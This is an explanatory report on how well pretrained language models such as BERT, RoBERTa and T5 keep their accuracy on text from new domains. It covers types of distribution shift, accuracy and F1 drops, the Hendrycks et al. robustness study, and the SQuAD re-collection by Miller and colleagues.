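# How well pretrained language models generalize to new text domains and tasks

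## What counts as out-of-distribution text

A language model is a computer program that learns the patterns of text by predicting words from the words around them. With some further training, or with instructions alone, it can do tasks such as judging whether a review is favorable or finding the answer to a question in a document. People often use the model on text from a different source than the examples it learned the task from. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is the problem of how much accuracy the model keeps on such text. The problem arises in most of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language.

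A typical case is a sentiment classifier trained on product reviews and tested on tweets. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a Google language model, on 30,000 Amazon product reviews to label text as positive, negative or neutral. They took the labels from the star ratings, using five stars for positive, one for negative and three for neutral, and discarded the other reviews. The classifier labeled 90.94% of unseen Amazon reviews correctly, but 49.90% of tweets.

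Reviews and tweets differ in several ways. The training reviews average about 72 words and the tweets about 19. The reviews are about products, while the tweets are about whatever was popular on Twitter, including bands, football clubs and politicians. Reviewers label their own text by choosing a star rating, but someone else has to read each tweet and decide what its author felt. The 49.90% figure combines the effects of all these differences, and much of the research on the subject is an attempt to separate them.

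### How a pretrained model comes to do a task

For a long time, the standard method in NLP was to train a model only on labeled examples of one task. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) dates the end of that period to 2017–2019, when pretraining took over. Pretraining is a first, general round of training in which a model learns to predict words in a large body of text. The text already contains the correct words, so nobody has to label it.

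A pretrained model can be applied to a task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues the training on labeled examples of one task, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It typically takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few solved examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 had room for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Zero-shot use gives the model only an instruction and the input, without demonstrations.

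Brown and colleagues had a reason to expect fine-tuned and prompted models to generalize differently. A large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn the dataset's peculiarities along with the task. A handful of demonstrations gives it less opportunity to do so, and with an instruction alone, it can be misled only by patterns found throughout the pretraining text. The argument is plausible, but the GPT-3 paper did not test it, since its experiments included no fine-tuned version of GPT-3.

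Most of the evidence on the question comes from three tasks:

| Task | Example input | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | "I love this movie." | Positive |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | Premise: "Two dogs are running through a field." Hypothesis: "There are some animals outdoors." | Entailment |
| Extractive question answering | Passage: "The library opened in 1904 and moved to its present building in 1961." Question: "When did the library move?" | "1961" |

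The sentiment item comes from Liu and colleagues, who also show how to turn it into a prompt by adding "Overall, it was a ___ movie" and checking which word the model rates most probable in the gap. The NLI item comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, a 2023 survey by Yang, Song and colleagues. In NLI, the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). With the same premise, "Pets are sitting" would be a contradiction. The library question is invented in the style of SQuAD, a widely used dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. In extractive question answering, the model must answer with a span of words from the passage.

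### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain usually means a body of text with a common source, topic, genre or style. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) points out that the field has no consistent definition of the word, and instead defines a domain formally as a joint probability distribution P(X,Y), where X is the input text and Y the correct output. This distribution gives the probability of drawing each pair of text and output from the domain. A shift from a source domain S to a target domain T means that P_S(X,Y) ≠ P_T(X,Y).

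That condition is very easy to meet. Any two collections of text differ somehow, so the inequality tells us little until we know what kind of difference it is. The usual first step is to split the joint distribution into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which texts turn up, and P(Y|X) describes which label a given text gets.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the correct label for any given input stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on reviews of kitchen goods might be applied to reviews of novels, where phrases like "gripping plot" replace phrases like "sturdy handle". In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that covariate shift was by far the most commonly studied type of shift.

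The probability of a label given the text, P(Y|X), can also change between domains. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A classifier that sees only those words can't be right in both domains, so it is unclear what good generalization would mean here. Adding the product category to the input removes the conflict because the two inputs are then different.

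The move from Amazon to Twitter probably contains a shift of this sort in its neutral class. A three-star review often weighs merits against faults. *SemEval-2016 Task 4* (Nakov, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) also labels tweets that express no opinion as "neutral", because annotators had never reliably separated the two groups. A model that learned "neutral" from star ratings has therefore learned a somewhat different category. The problem is not limited to these two datasets. *DynaSent* (Potts and Geiger, 2020) introduces a sentiment benchmark and presents evidence that its neutral class is more coherent than the comparable class in other benchmarks. Some of the loss on tweets may therefore come from a disagreement about what the label means, but we cannot determine how much from accuracy alone.

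Another kind of change involves spurious cues, features that predict the label in the training data but not in general. In Yang and colleagues' example, "I like this movie", the word "like" should determine the label. But if most training sentences containing "movie" are positive, a model may rely on "movie" instead. Such cues are well documented in popular NLI datasets, where a negation in the hypothesis suggests contradiction and short hypotheses tend to be entailed, so a model can often predict the label without the premise.

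It is worth seeing how this fits the formula, because at first sight it looks like a change in P(Y|X). Let c be a cue, such as the word "not" in the hypothesis. How well the cue predicts a label y is an average over all the texts x that contain it:

P(y|c) = Σ P(y|x) · P(x|c)

The mix of texts that contain a given cue, P(x|c), can change while the correct label for each text, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, if 80 of every 100 training pairs with "not" in the hypothesis are contradictions, but only 30 of every 100 such test pairs are, a model that always answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not" drops from 80% to 30% accuracy on these pairs. Because only the mix of texts changes, Hupkes and colleagues classify challenge sets, which contain examples written or selected to defeat such cues, as covariate shift.

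The case still deserves its own name, since a model can fail on text that contains no unfamiliar words or topics. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a paper about tabular data, distinguishes diversity shift, where inputs come from a region the model never saw in training, from correlation shift, where a spurious pattern in the training data no longer holds or is reversed. The library question illustrates the difference. If every training passage contained a single date, a model could answer all "when" questions by picking out the date. That method would be unreliable on a passage with two dates, even if its subject were ordinary.

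Real changes of domain rarely involve only one kind of shift. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a new text domain often unintentionally changes the labels too, but they still count such cases as covariate shift if the task stays the same. This convention is reasonable for sorting papers, but it means that the term "covariate shift" in the literature often reflects an unchecked assumption about the data.

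### Three distributions

Before about 2018, two datasets were usually enough to describe an experiment: the labeled training data and the test data. Some models did start from word vectors, lists of numbers that represent words and come from unlabeled text, but Liu and colleagues note that these made up only a limited part of the final model. With a fully pretrained model there are three distributions to keep track of:

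- the pretraining text;
- the task's labeled data, whether for fine-tuning or as demonstrations in the prompt;
- the test data.

"Out-of-distribution" is ambiguous because the test data can be close to the pretraining data but far from the labeled data, or the reverse. For the T5 model above, tweets come from a different source than the labeled data, but whether they also differ from the pretraining text depends on how many tweets, or web pages quoting tweets, that text contained. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that a loss of accuracy may measure the distance between the test data and all the text the model was trained on, including pretraining text, rather than the distance between the labeled data and the test data. They call designing a better evaluation procedure an open problem.

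Yuan and colleagues, who experimented with large prompted models, say it is "ambiguous" which of their datasets are out-of-distribution for such models. The only shift they regard as confirmed is one in time, where the test data is newer than the pretraining text. Outsiders often cannot check for other shifts because the developers have not released the pretraining text. Hupkes and colleagues found that a growing share of papers simply assumed a shift between training and test data, and they suspect that large, undisclosed corpora are the main cause.

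Computer vision has the same problem, and it is easier to see there. An older benchmark tested image classifiers on blurred or heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observe that image collections scraped from the web contain many such pictures, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle unfamiliar images. They designed six new distortions to replace the old ones.

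Researchers disagree about how to define distribution shift for in-context learning. Hupkes and colleagues treat a prompted model as having no training set, so the only shift they consider is between pretraining text and test data. Calderon and colleagues treat the demonstrations as the source domain, so a model with Amazon reviews in its prompt and a tweet to classify faces a domain shift. The second convention seems more useful because it allows a direct comparison with fine-tuning. It also fits *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, which describes the model as combining information about the local task from prompt examples with what it learned in pretraining.

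In this report, text is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the labeled examples or demonstrations that the model received for the task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another source. Two other terms describe how the test data relate to the pretraining text. Coverage means that the pretraining text includes similar text, and contamination means that the training data include the test examples themselves or labeled examples of the task. Strictly, neither "in-distribution" nor "out-of-distribution" applies to a zero-shot model, which receives no labeled examples for the task. When a study reports a zero-shot score on an "OOD" dataset, the dataset is OOD relative to the training data of the fine-tuned models in the same comparison.

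### Accuracy, F1 and the drop

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right. It can make a model look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. In the tweet collection of Nakov and colleagues, 10,342 of the 20,632 test tweets are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 50%.

F1 is a common alternative. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the items truly carrying the label that the model finds. F1 combines them:

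F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labels 100 tweets positive and 60 of them are, its precision is 0.60. If the data contain 150 positive tweets, its recall is 60/150, or 0.40, and its F1 is 0.48. Nakov and colleagues average the F1 of the positive and negative classes, so the program that always answers "neutral" scores zero. In extractive question answering, the same formula applies to the words of a single answer. If the correct span is "1961" and the model selects "in 1961", precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Papers usually multiply these figures by 100.

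The drop is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score, in points. For the classifier trained on Amazon reviews and tested on tweets it is

90.94 − 49.90 = 41.04 points.

A drop can also be negative. The same T5 model scored 92.69 on movie reviews from IMDb, a drop of −1.75. The IMDb test is probably easier because it has only positive and negative reviews, so the higher score does not show that the model had learned more about films than about products. The drop alone cannot separate a failure to generalize from a change in test difficulty. Later work introduced refinements to separate the two, including effective robustness and the distinction between source drop and target drop.

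Even the tweet score of 49.90% is hard to interpret. Yuan and colleagues write that they balanced the labels of their tweets, which means a constant answer would score 33%. But they list 20,622 test tweets, nearly the size of the whole collection that Nakov and colleagues describe, and balancing that collection would have left fewer than 10,000. The test set therefore may not be balanced, and 49.90% could be no better than a constant answer would achieve.

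### What each kind of study can reveal

What an experiment can show depends on which of the three distributions the researchers control. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured generalization on seven datasets with realistic shifts. Comparing pretrained models with older ones on the same labeled data and test data shows whether pretraining helps, but not whether the gain comes from better generalization or from pretraining on text similar to the test data. Test sets written after the model was trained rule out memorized answers, and scores from many models show what out-of-distribution accuracy to expect at a given in-distribution accuracy. Suites of datasets chosen for their difficulty show how large losses can get, but not their typical size. Training and testing on every pair of domains is laborious, but it lets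 researchers distinguish a hard target domain from poor transfer. Challenge sets can expose reliance on a particular cue, but they don't show how often that cue misleads in ordinary text.

Comparisons of large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones help someone choose between them, but cannot explain the result, because the models differ in size and pretraining as well as in method. To explain it, researchers have to prompt and fine-tune the same model. Tests on sources or whole tasks left out of training come closest to the situation of a user with a new problem, provided that the pretraining text did not already contain the test material. Experimenters can fix all three distributions exactly only with artificial data, and they then need a further argument to apply the results to natural language. Where developers have made the pretraining text available, researchers can search it to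 check whether a test set was unfamiliar to the model.

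## Pretrained transformers compared with earlier models

By 2020, pretrained models such as Google's BERT were approaching human scores on many NLP tests. In most of those tests, the training and test items came from the same source, so the scores did not show how much of the progress would carry over to text from other sources. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT, several related models and a range of older models on the same labeled data, then tested them on text from elsewhere.

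### Seven datasets and thirteen models

For the experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues needed text from different sources that could be used for the same task. Some datasets record where each item came from, so the researchers could split these by source. They also paired two separate datasets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb.

| Data | Task | Sources compared | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | Positive or negative review | Short reviews by critics; long reviews by ordinary viewers | Accuracy |
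| Yelp | Positive or negative review | American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants | Accuracy |
| Amazon | Star rating from 1 to 5 | Five kinds of clothing; music and movies | Accuracy |
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | Two sets of captions; two sets of news sentences | Correlation with human ratings |
| ReCoRD | Questions about news articles | CNN; Daily Mail | Exact match with the correct answer |
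| MNLI | NLI | Telephone calls; letters; face-to-face conversation | Accuracy |

The thirteen models fall into three groups. The simplest is a bag-of-words model, which records the words in a text and ignores their order.

The second group of models starts from word2vec or GloVe, two collections of word vectors. Each word has the same vector in every sentence. To represent a text, some models average the vectors. Others use a convolutional network (ConvNet), which processes short runs of neighboring words, or an LSTM, which processes the words in order and keeps a running memory. The ConvNets and LSTMs start from random weights and learn only from the task's labeled examples.

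The third group consists of pretrained transformers. A transformer is a network that uses a mechanism called attention, which lets the representation of each word draw on all the other words in the input. In these models the whole network is pretrained, not only the word vectors. The group includes BERT Base and BERT Large; RoBERTa, a Facebook model similar to BERT Large but pretrained on more text; ALBERT, a version of BERT with fewer weights; and DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate BERT.

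### How far the scores fell

The largest contrast was on STS-B. After training on image captions, an LSTM with word2vec vectors scored 75.7 (correlation multiplied by 100) on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the LSTM's decline as "over 35%", but it fell 37.4 points, which is about half its starting score.

Transformers could also do badly on this task. When models trained on news headlines were tested on paraphrase pairs from other news text, RoBERTa's score fell from 91.3 to 75.5 and BERT Large's from 88.3 to 63.6. The LSTM's score fell from 66.2 to −1.9, which means its ratings were essentially uncorrelated with the human ones.

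Some of BERT's advantage over the older models on STS-B may come from how it processes sentence pairs rather than from pretraining. The older models turned each sentence into a vector separately and then compared the two vectors, whereas BERT processes both sentences together and can match them word by word.

The film reviews gave a less dramatic result. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the drop in parentheses (rounding explains differences of 0.1).

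| Model | SST-2, tested on SST-2 | SST-2, tested on IMDb | IMDb, tested on IMDb | IMDb, tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6 | 73.9 (6.8) | 85.9 | 78.3 (7.6) |
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 (9.5) | 89.9 | 63.7 (26.3) |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 (5.3) | 91.3 | 79.9 (11.4) |
| ConvNet, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 (3.8) | 91.0 | 80.0 (10.9) |
| BERT Base | 91.9 | 87.5 (4.4) | 91.8 | 87.6 (4.3) |
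| BERT Large | 93.6 | 88.3 (5.3) | 92.9 | 88.6 (4.3) |
| RoBERTa | 95.6 | 92.8 (2.8) | 94.3 | 91.0 (3.4) |

The transformers had the highest out-of-distribution accuracy in both directions, but their accuracy did not always drop the least. After training on SST-2, the ConvNet with GloVe vectors lost 3.8 points, less than either version of BERT.

ReCoRD shows why the drop in score between domains can mislead. BERT Base lost 6.6 points when it moved from CNN to the Daily Mail but gained 3.6 when it moved the other way, apparently because the Daily Mail questions are harder. Comparing scores on the same test set removes that effect. On the Daily Mail questions, BERT Base scored 48.2 after training on the Daily Mail and 46.7 after training on CNN, which is 1.5 points lower. The older model, a question-answering system built on GloVe, scored 30.8 and 29.7, a loss of 1.1. BERT was much better at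 answering the questions but no better at moving between news sources.

On MNLI, a BERT Base model trained on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. These differences are very small, but the published MNLI results cover only transformers, so we cannot tell whether an LSTM would have done worse. The Amazon results cover only BERT Base, which generalized well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

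The Yelp results do include the older models, and there the transformers' advantage nearly disappears. Averaged over all twelve transfers from one cuisine to another, the drop is 0.8 points for BERT Base, 0.9 for RoBERTa and 0.8 for the LSTM with word2vec. Only the bag-of-words model and the averaged word vectors had clearly larger drops, of 2.4 to 3.9 points. The evidence that pretrained transformers have smaller drops than LSTMs and ConvNets therefore comes mainly from STS-B and the film reviews.

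### Unfamiliar text and wrong labels

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence falls when it receives text unlike its training data. If it does, a system could refuse to answer or pass the text to a person. They trained classifiers on SST-2 and gave them text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of the text from these other datasets and measured the false alarm rate, which is the share of SST-2 reviews also flagged. Random confidence scores would give a false alarm rate of 95%.

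The LSTM with word2vec had an average rate of 92.2%, and the bag-of-words model 88.4%. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model reached 100%, which is worse than chance, because it typically assigned higher confidence to posts on subjects like motorcycles and computer hardware than to film reviews. BERT Large had the best average, 30.5%. RoBERTa generalized best but had a higher rate of 43.0%, so better generalization does not always come with better detection. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), however, found that RoBERTa was better than BERT at detection on other data.

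Pretraining can make a model less sensitive to a change of text without making it less sensitive to errors in the training labels. In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) took ten models from the same study and randomly flipped some of the labels on their training reviews. With 30% of the labels flipped, BERT Base fell from 91.36% to 80.39%, while the LSTM with word2vec fell only from 86.25% to 82.93%. RoBERTa also lost more than the LSTM but stayed ahead of it, at 88.65%.

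### Possible explanations

The smaller drops may be due to higher overall accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors everywhere will usually lose fewer points too. *Cross-Domain Generalization of Neural Constituency Parsers* (2019) found that pretrained word vectors reduced the errors of parsers, programs that analyze grammar, by similar proportions in and out of domain. If a parser's error rates were 10% in domain and 20% out of domain, cutting both by a quarter would shrink the gap from 10 points to 7.5 without making the parser better at transfer in particular.

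Hendrycks and colleagues call this explanation flawed, and their film-review results support them. After training on IMDb, the LSTM with GloVe scored 91.3% on IMDb and 79.9% on SST-2, while BERT Base scored 91.8% and 87.6%. BERT's half-point lead on IMDb is unlikely to account for its 7.7-point lead on SST-2.

The amount of pretraining text alone does not explain the advantage either. BERT was trained on roughly 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the GloVe vectors were trained on roughly 840 billion. But GloVe reduces its text to one vector per word, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether more text would help a transformer.

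Another explanation is that diverse text helps. Hendrycks and colleagues point to RoBERTa, which had smaller drops than BERT Large on the film reviews. *RoBERTa* (2019), which introduced the model, reports training on over 160GB of text from five corpora, including BERT's original 16GB. *Accenture at CheckThat! 2020* (2020) also lists changes to the training procedure, including more training steps, bigger batches, longer sequences and a different way of hiding words. Comparing the two models therefore cannot separate the effects of diversity, quantity and the new training procedure.

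For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues divided the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, into nine categories and pretrained nine models of the same design, each without one of the categories. They fine-tuned every model on one question-answering dataset, Natural Questions, and tested it on 27 datasets from many domains. Leaving out books removed 7% of the text and lowered the average score by 2.7 points, while leaving out code and mathematics removed 19% and lowered it by only 0.1 points. The kind of text mattered more here than the amount, although the researchers trained each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

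Their results also suggest how diverse text helps. Scores on academic questions fell by 5.9 without Common Crawl, a large general scrape of the web, but rose by 2.2 without the academic papers. Longpre and colleagues suspect that the web and books already cover academic topics well. If so, diverse text may help largely because it is more likely to include something like the test data, which doesn't necessarily mean the model generalizes better.

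Other evidence on diversity is mixed. *Probing Across Time* (2021) tested RoBERTa's linguistic and factual knowledge and found that it learned more from a larger, more diverse corpus, but no more from 12GB of Wikipedia than from 4GB. In computer vision, *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that the quantity of data was the main factor in robustness. Using a quarter as many classes of image, with four times as many images in each, made no difference.

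The last explanation is self-supervision: learning to predict words may help whatever the text. Every transformer in the 2020 study had both this training and a large corpus, so the study cannot separate their effects. Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) did so in *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* by pretraining a small transformer only on the text of each task's own training set. Averaged over ten datasets, this helped slightly more than pretraining on books and Wikipedia. On MNLI it helped less, raising accuracy from 65.5% without pretraining to 78.4%, compared with 82.3% for the large corpus. However, these tests were in-distribution, so they do not show that word prediction alone helps a model stay accurate on text from a new source.

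### Model size and compression

Larger transformers did not have smaller drops in accuracy. BERT Base and BERT Large both lost 4.3 points when trained on IMDb and tested on SST-2, and BERT Large lost more than BERT Base when the datasets were swapped. BERT Large was still more accurate on the new text both times, so it is the better choice of the two for these reviews.

The effect of model size seems to depend on the test. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that larger models and more pretraining data helped on challenge sets. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) varied model size, pretraining data and adaptation method across 14 datasets. It found that models that needed fewer labeled examples were more robust on average only for some tasks and changes in the data.

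Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that distillation, the training of a small model to imitate a larger one, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT scored 10.2 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, while BERT Base scored 6.6 points lower. This is weak evidence, because most of both drops comes from the Daily Mail test being harder, and DistilBERT's average score rose slightly when the Yelp cuisine changed. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (Du, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence. It found that compressed models did significantly worse than the originals on out-of-distribution tests despite similar in-distribution scores.

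### Separating pretraining from architecture

The 2020 study included no transformer without pretraining and no LSTM or ConvNet pretrained as a whole network, so its main comparison changed architecture and pretraining together. Later studies changed only one of the two at a time.

In *Are Pre-trained Convolutions Better than Pre-trained Transformers?*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2021) pretrained ConvNets and transformers on the same web text for the same number of steps. Pretraining helped both kinds about equally. Most of their tests were in-distribution, but one had the models translate new combinations of familiar words and structures into logical formulas. The transformer scored 77.5% on that test and the ConvNet scored 76.9%.

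Pretraining can also help LSTMs generalize. ELMo is a pretrained LSTM that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) tested how well ELMo finds names in text, compared with a version reduced to fixed word vectors. What ELMo had learned about context in pretraining helped particularly out of domain, and most in the genres furthest from the news text used for training.

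Transformers without pretraining can transfer very badly. *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy for self-supervised training* (2025) used text from ICLR, a machine learning conference, to train models to represent sentences, then tested them on a broad benchmark. A transformer that started from random weights scored 18.9 points below a pretrained one, and even a simple table of word vectors did better, scoring 13.4 points below the pretrained transformer.

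*Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) compared a small T5 model with and without its pretrained weights. One task was to turn commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into sequences of actions. Pretraining helped when the test commands used a familiar word like "jump" in new combinations, but it lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5% when the test commands were longer than those in training.

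Architecture can still matter when the pretraining text is narrow. In *How Does Sequence Modeling Architecture Influence Base Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) pretrained transformers and newer alternatives, such as Mamba and RWKV, on general web text, then tested how well they predicted words in scientific papers, computer code and a question-and-answer site. Among models that predicted the pretraining text equally well, transformers did best on these unseen domains. When the researchers included all the domains in pretraining, the difference nearly disappeared. This suggests that broad pretraining coverage can hide differences in how well architectures generalize, although they measured word prediction rather than accuracy on a task.

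### When pretraining should help

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, offer a mathematical reason why the benefit varies. They analyze logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of the input. Under mild conditions, training on labeled data leads to the weights

ŵ = w* + proj(w₀)

where w₀ is the starting weights and w* depends only on the labeled data. The term proj(w₀) is the part of the starting weights at right angles to every training input, which training never changes. Pretraining can affect the final model only through this term.

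Suppose the features are the words in a review, and "unputdownable" never appears in the training reviews. Its weight keeps its starting value, which is arbitrary in a model trained from scratch but could be useful after pretraining. If the training data cover every word and combination in the test reviews, the starting weights make no difference. Pretraining would not, for example, stop the model from relying on a spurious cue that the labeled data support.

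Large networks are more complicated than this, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They compared the accuracy of 55 pretrained models with the accuracy expected based on 78 models trained from scratch. No pretrained model beat the expected accuracy by more than 1.8 points on new photographs that closely resembled the training images, but some beat it by much more on sketches of the same objects. People probably praise and criticize Italian and Japanese restaurants in much the same words, so if the pattern also holds for text, it may explain why pretraining made so little difference to the Yelp drops.

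Most of the shifts in the 2020 study were mild in this sense, and later researchers found even SST-2 and IMDb to be very similar. RoBERTa's pretraining text also included 76GB of news articles, which may partly explain its steady scores on CNN and the Daily Mail. All the transformers were fine-tuned models from 2018 to 2020, so these results don't show how a large prompted model would compare.

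## Newly written test sets and trends across many models

Researchers often measure generalization by training a model on one existing dataset and testing it on another, but two datasets rarely differ only in their text. SQuAD, for example, contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and NewsQA contains questions about CNN articles. SQuAD's question writers could see the passage, while NewsQA's saw only the article's headline and a summary. If a model trained on SQuAD does badly on NewsQA, the cause could be the news text, the phrasing of the questions or differences in how people marked the answers. Even human scores on the two datasets differ by 10 F1 points, according to *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020).

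*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained systems on six question-answering datasets, including SQuAD and NewsQA, and the organizers tested them on twelve others. The teams received sample questions from six of the test datasets but did not know which the other six were. The test passages included biomedical abstracts, film plots, school textbooks and lecture transcripts. BERT Large, the organizers' stronger baseline, averaged 76.3 F1 on the six familiar datasets and 61.8 on the twelve new ones. The winning system, from Baidu, scored 84.1 and 72.5. Systems that did better on the familiar datasets also did better on the new ones.

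These averages combine many kinds of change. Four of the test datasets use Wikipedia passages, as SQuAD does, but BERT Large scored about 85 on one of them and 43.5 on another, so the source of the text can't explain the difference. The first has short passages and questions generated from templates, and the second has questions that require reasoning about quantities. Researchers still use these datasets to test language models out of distribution. For example, *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses six of them.

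### SQuAD's procedure repeated on new text

Miller and colleagues removed most of these other differences by repeating SQuAD's collection procedure on new passages. They used Wikipedia articles from the same list used for SQuAD, as they appeared in mid-2016, along with New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. From each source they selected passages of about the same lengths as SQuAD's.

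Crowdworkers then wrote and answered questions about the passages. They had the same instructions, screen layout, time per task and inflation-adjusted pay as the original workers. But the platform that had managed the original work no longer existed, and each worker handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article.

The researchers tested more than 100 models that others had submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard, using each submission's exact settings. For a human comparison, they practiced on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves.

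| New test set | Questions | Average model drop (F1) | Human drop (F1) | Slope of linear fit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The last two columns give the slope and R² of a straight line fitted to all the models, with the original SQuAD score on the horizontal axis and the new score on the vertical axis. A slope of 1.36 means that a model one point better on SQuAD was typically 1.36 points better on Amazon reviews. R² is the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

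The human scores show that the Amazon and Reddit questions are not much harder in themselves. People's scores fell 3.0 points on the Amazon questions and 2.7 on the new Wikipedia questions, so the change of text accounts for only about 0.3 points of the Amazon drop. The people tested were researchers who had practiced SQuAD's style of answer, so their scores reflect strong rather than average human performance.

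Miller and colleagues also checked whether scores dropped because the new sets contain more questions of difficult types. About 20% of the Reddit questions require general knowledge to connect the words of the question with those of the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. The researchers recalculated each model's average score by weighting its scores on each type of question to match the new mix, then did the same for types of answer and for differences in sentence structure. None of these adjustments accounted for more than a small part of the drops, so the models must have done worse on questions of the same type.

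### Dividing the loss into three gaps

A model can score lower on a new test set for reasons other than a change of text. Let S be the original test set and D the distribution it came from, and let S′ and D′ be the new test set and its distribution. If L is the model's average error, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first term is the adaptivity gap. Developers had compared their models on SQuAD's test set for years and kept the ones that scored well, so the scores could have become too optimistic even for ordinary Wikipedia text. The second term, the distribution gap, is the effect of moving from D to D′. The third, the generalization gap, comes from the random choice of questions for the new test set. It is small here, with confidence intervals averaging ±0.6 F1 on the new Wikipedia set.

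The new Wikipedia set makes it possible to estimate the first two gaps separately. BERT Large scored 92.7 on SQuAD, 90.8 on the new Wikipedia questions and 80.8 on the Amazon questions. The 1.9-point drop between the two Wikipedia sets includes any adaptivity gap and the effects of chance and small changes in procedure. The further 10.0-point drop comes from the change to Amazon reviews.

Miller and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between models' scores on the original SQuAD test set and their scores on fresh questions. If years of competition had inflated the original scores, the trend would have flattened toward the top, among the newest and highest-scoring models. XLNet, a pretrained transformer that led their group of models on SQuAD, lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set, while a much weaker model lost 0.7. But people also lost 2.7 points, and nobody had selected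 them for their SQuAD scores.

### Most models follow one trend

The better models had smaller drops on Amazon reviews, which could mean that they were more robust, but the results look different on a probit scale. This scale replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. It stretches the region near 100%, where each additional percentage point removes a larger share of the remaining errors. A line also fits the Amazon results better on this scale, with an R² of 0.94.

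The last column below converts some of the published scores to the probit scale before subtracting. BiDAF is a question-answering model from 2016, and XLNet-123 is a variant of XLNet.

| Model | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop in points | Drop on probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 0.59 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 | 0.57 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
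| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 0.57 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 0.75 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 | 0.24 |

BERT Large lost nine fewer points than BiDAF, but their drops are almost equal on the probit scale. BERT's smaller drop on this shift is therefore about what we would expect from its higher SQuAD score. Hendrycks and colleagues' results on film reviews contradicted that explanation, so whether pretraining gives extra robustness seems to depend on the shift.

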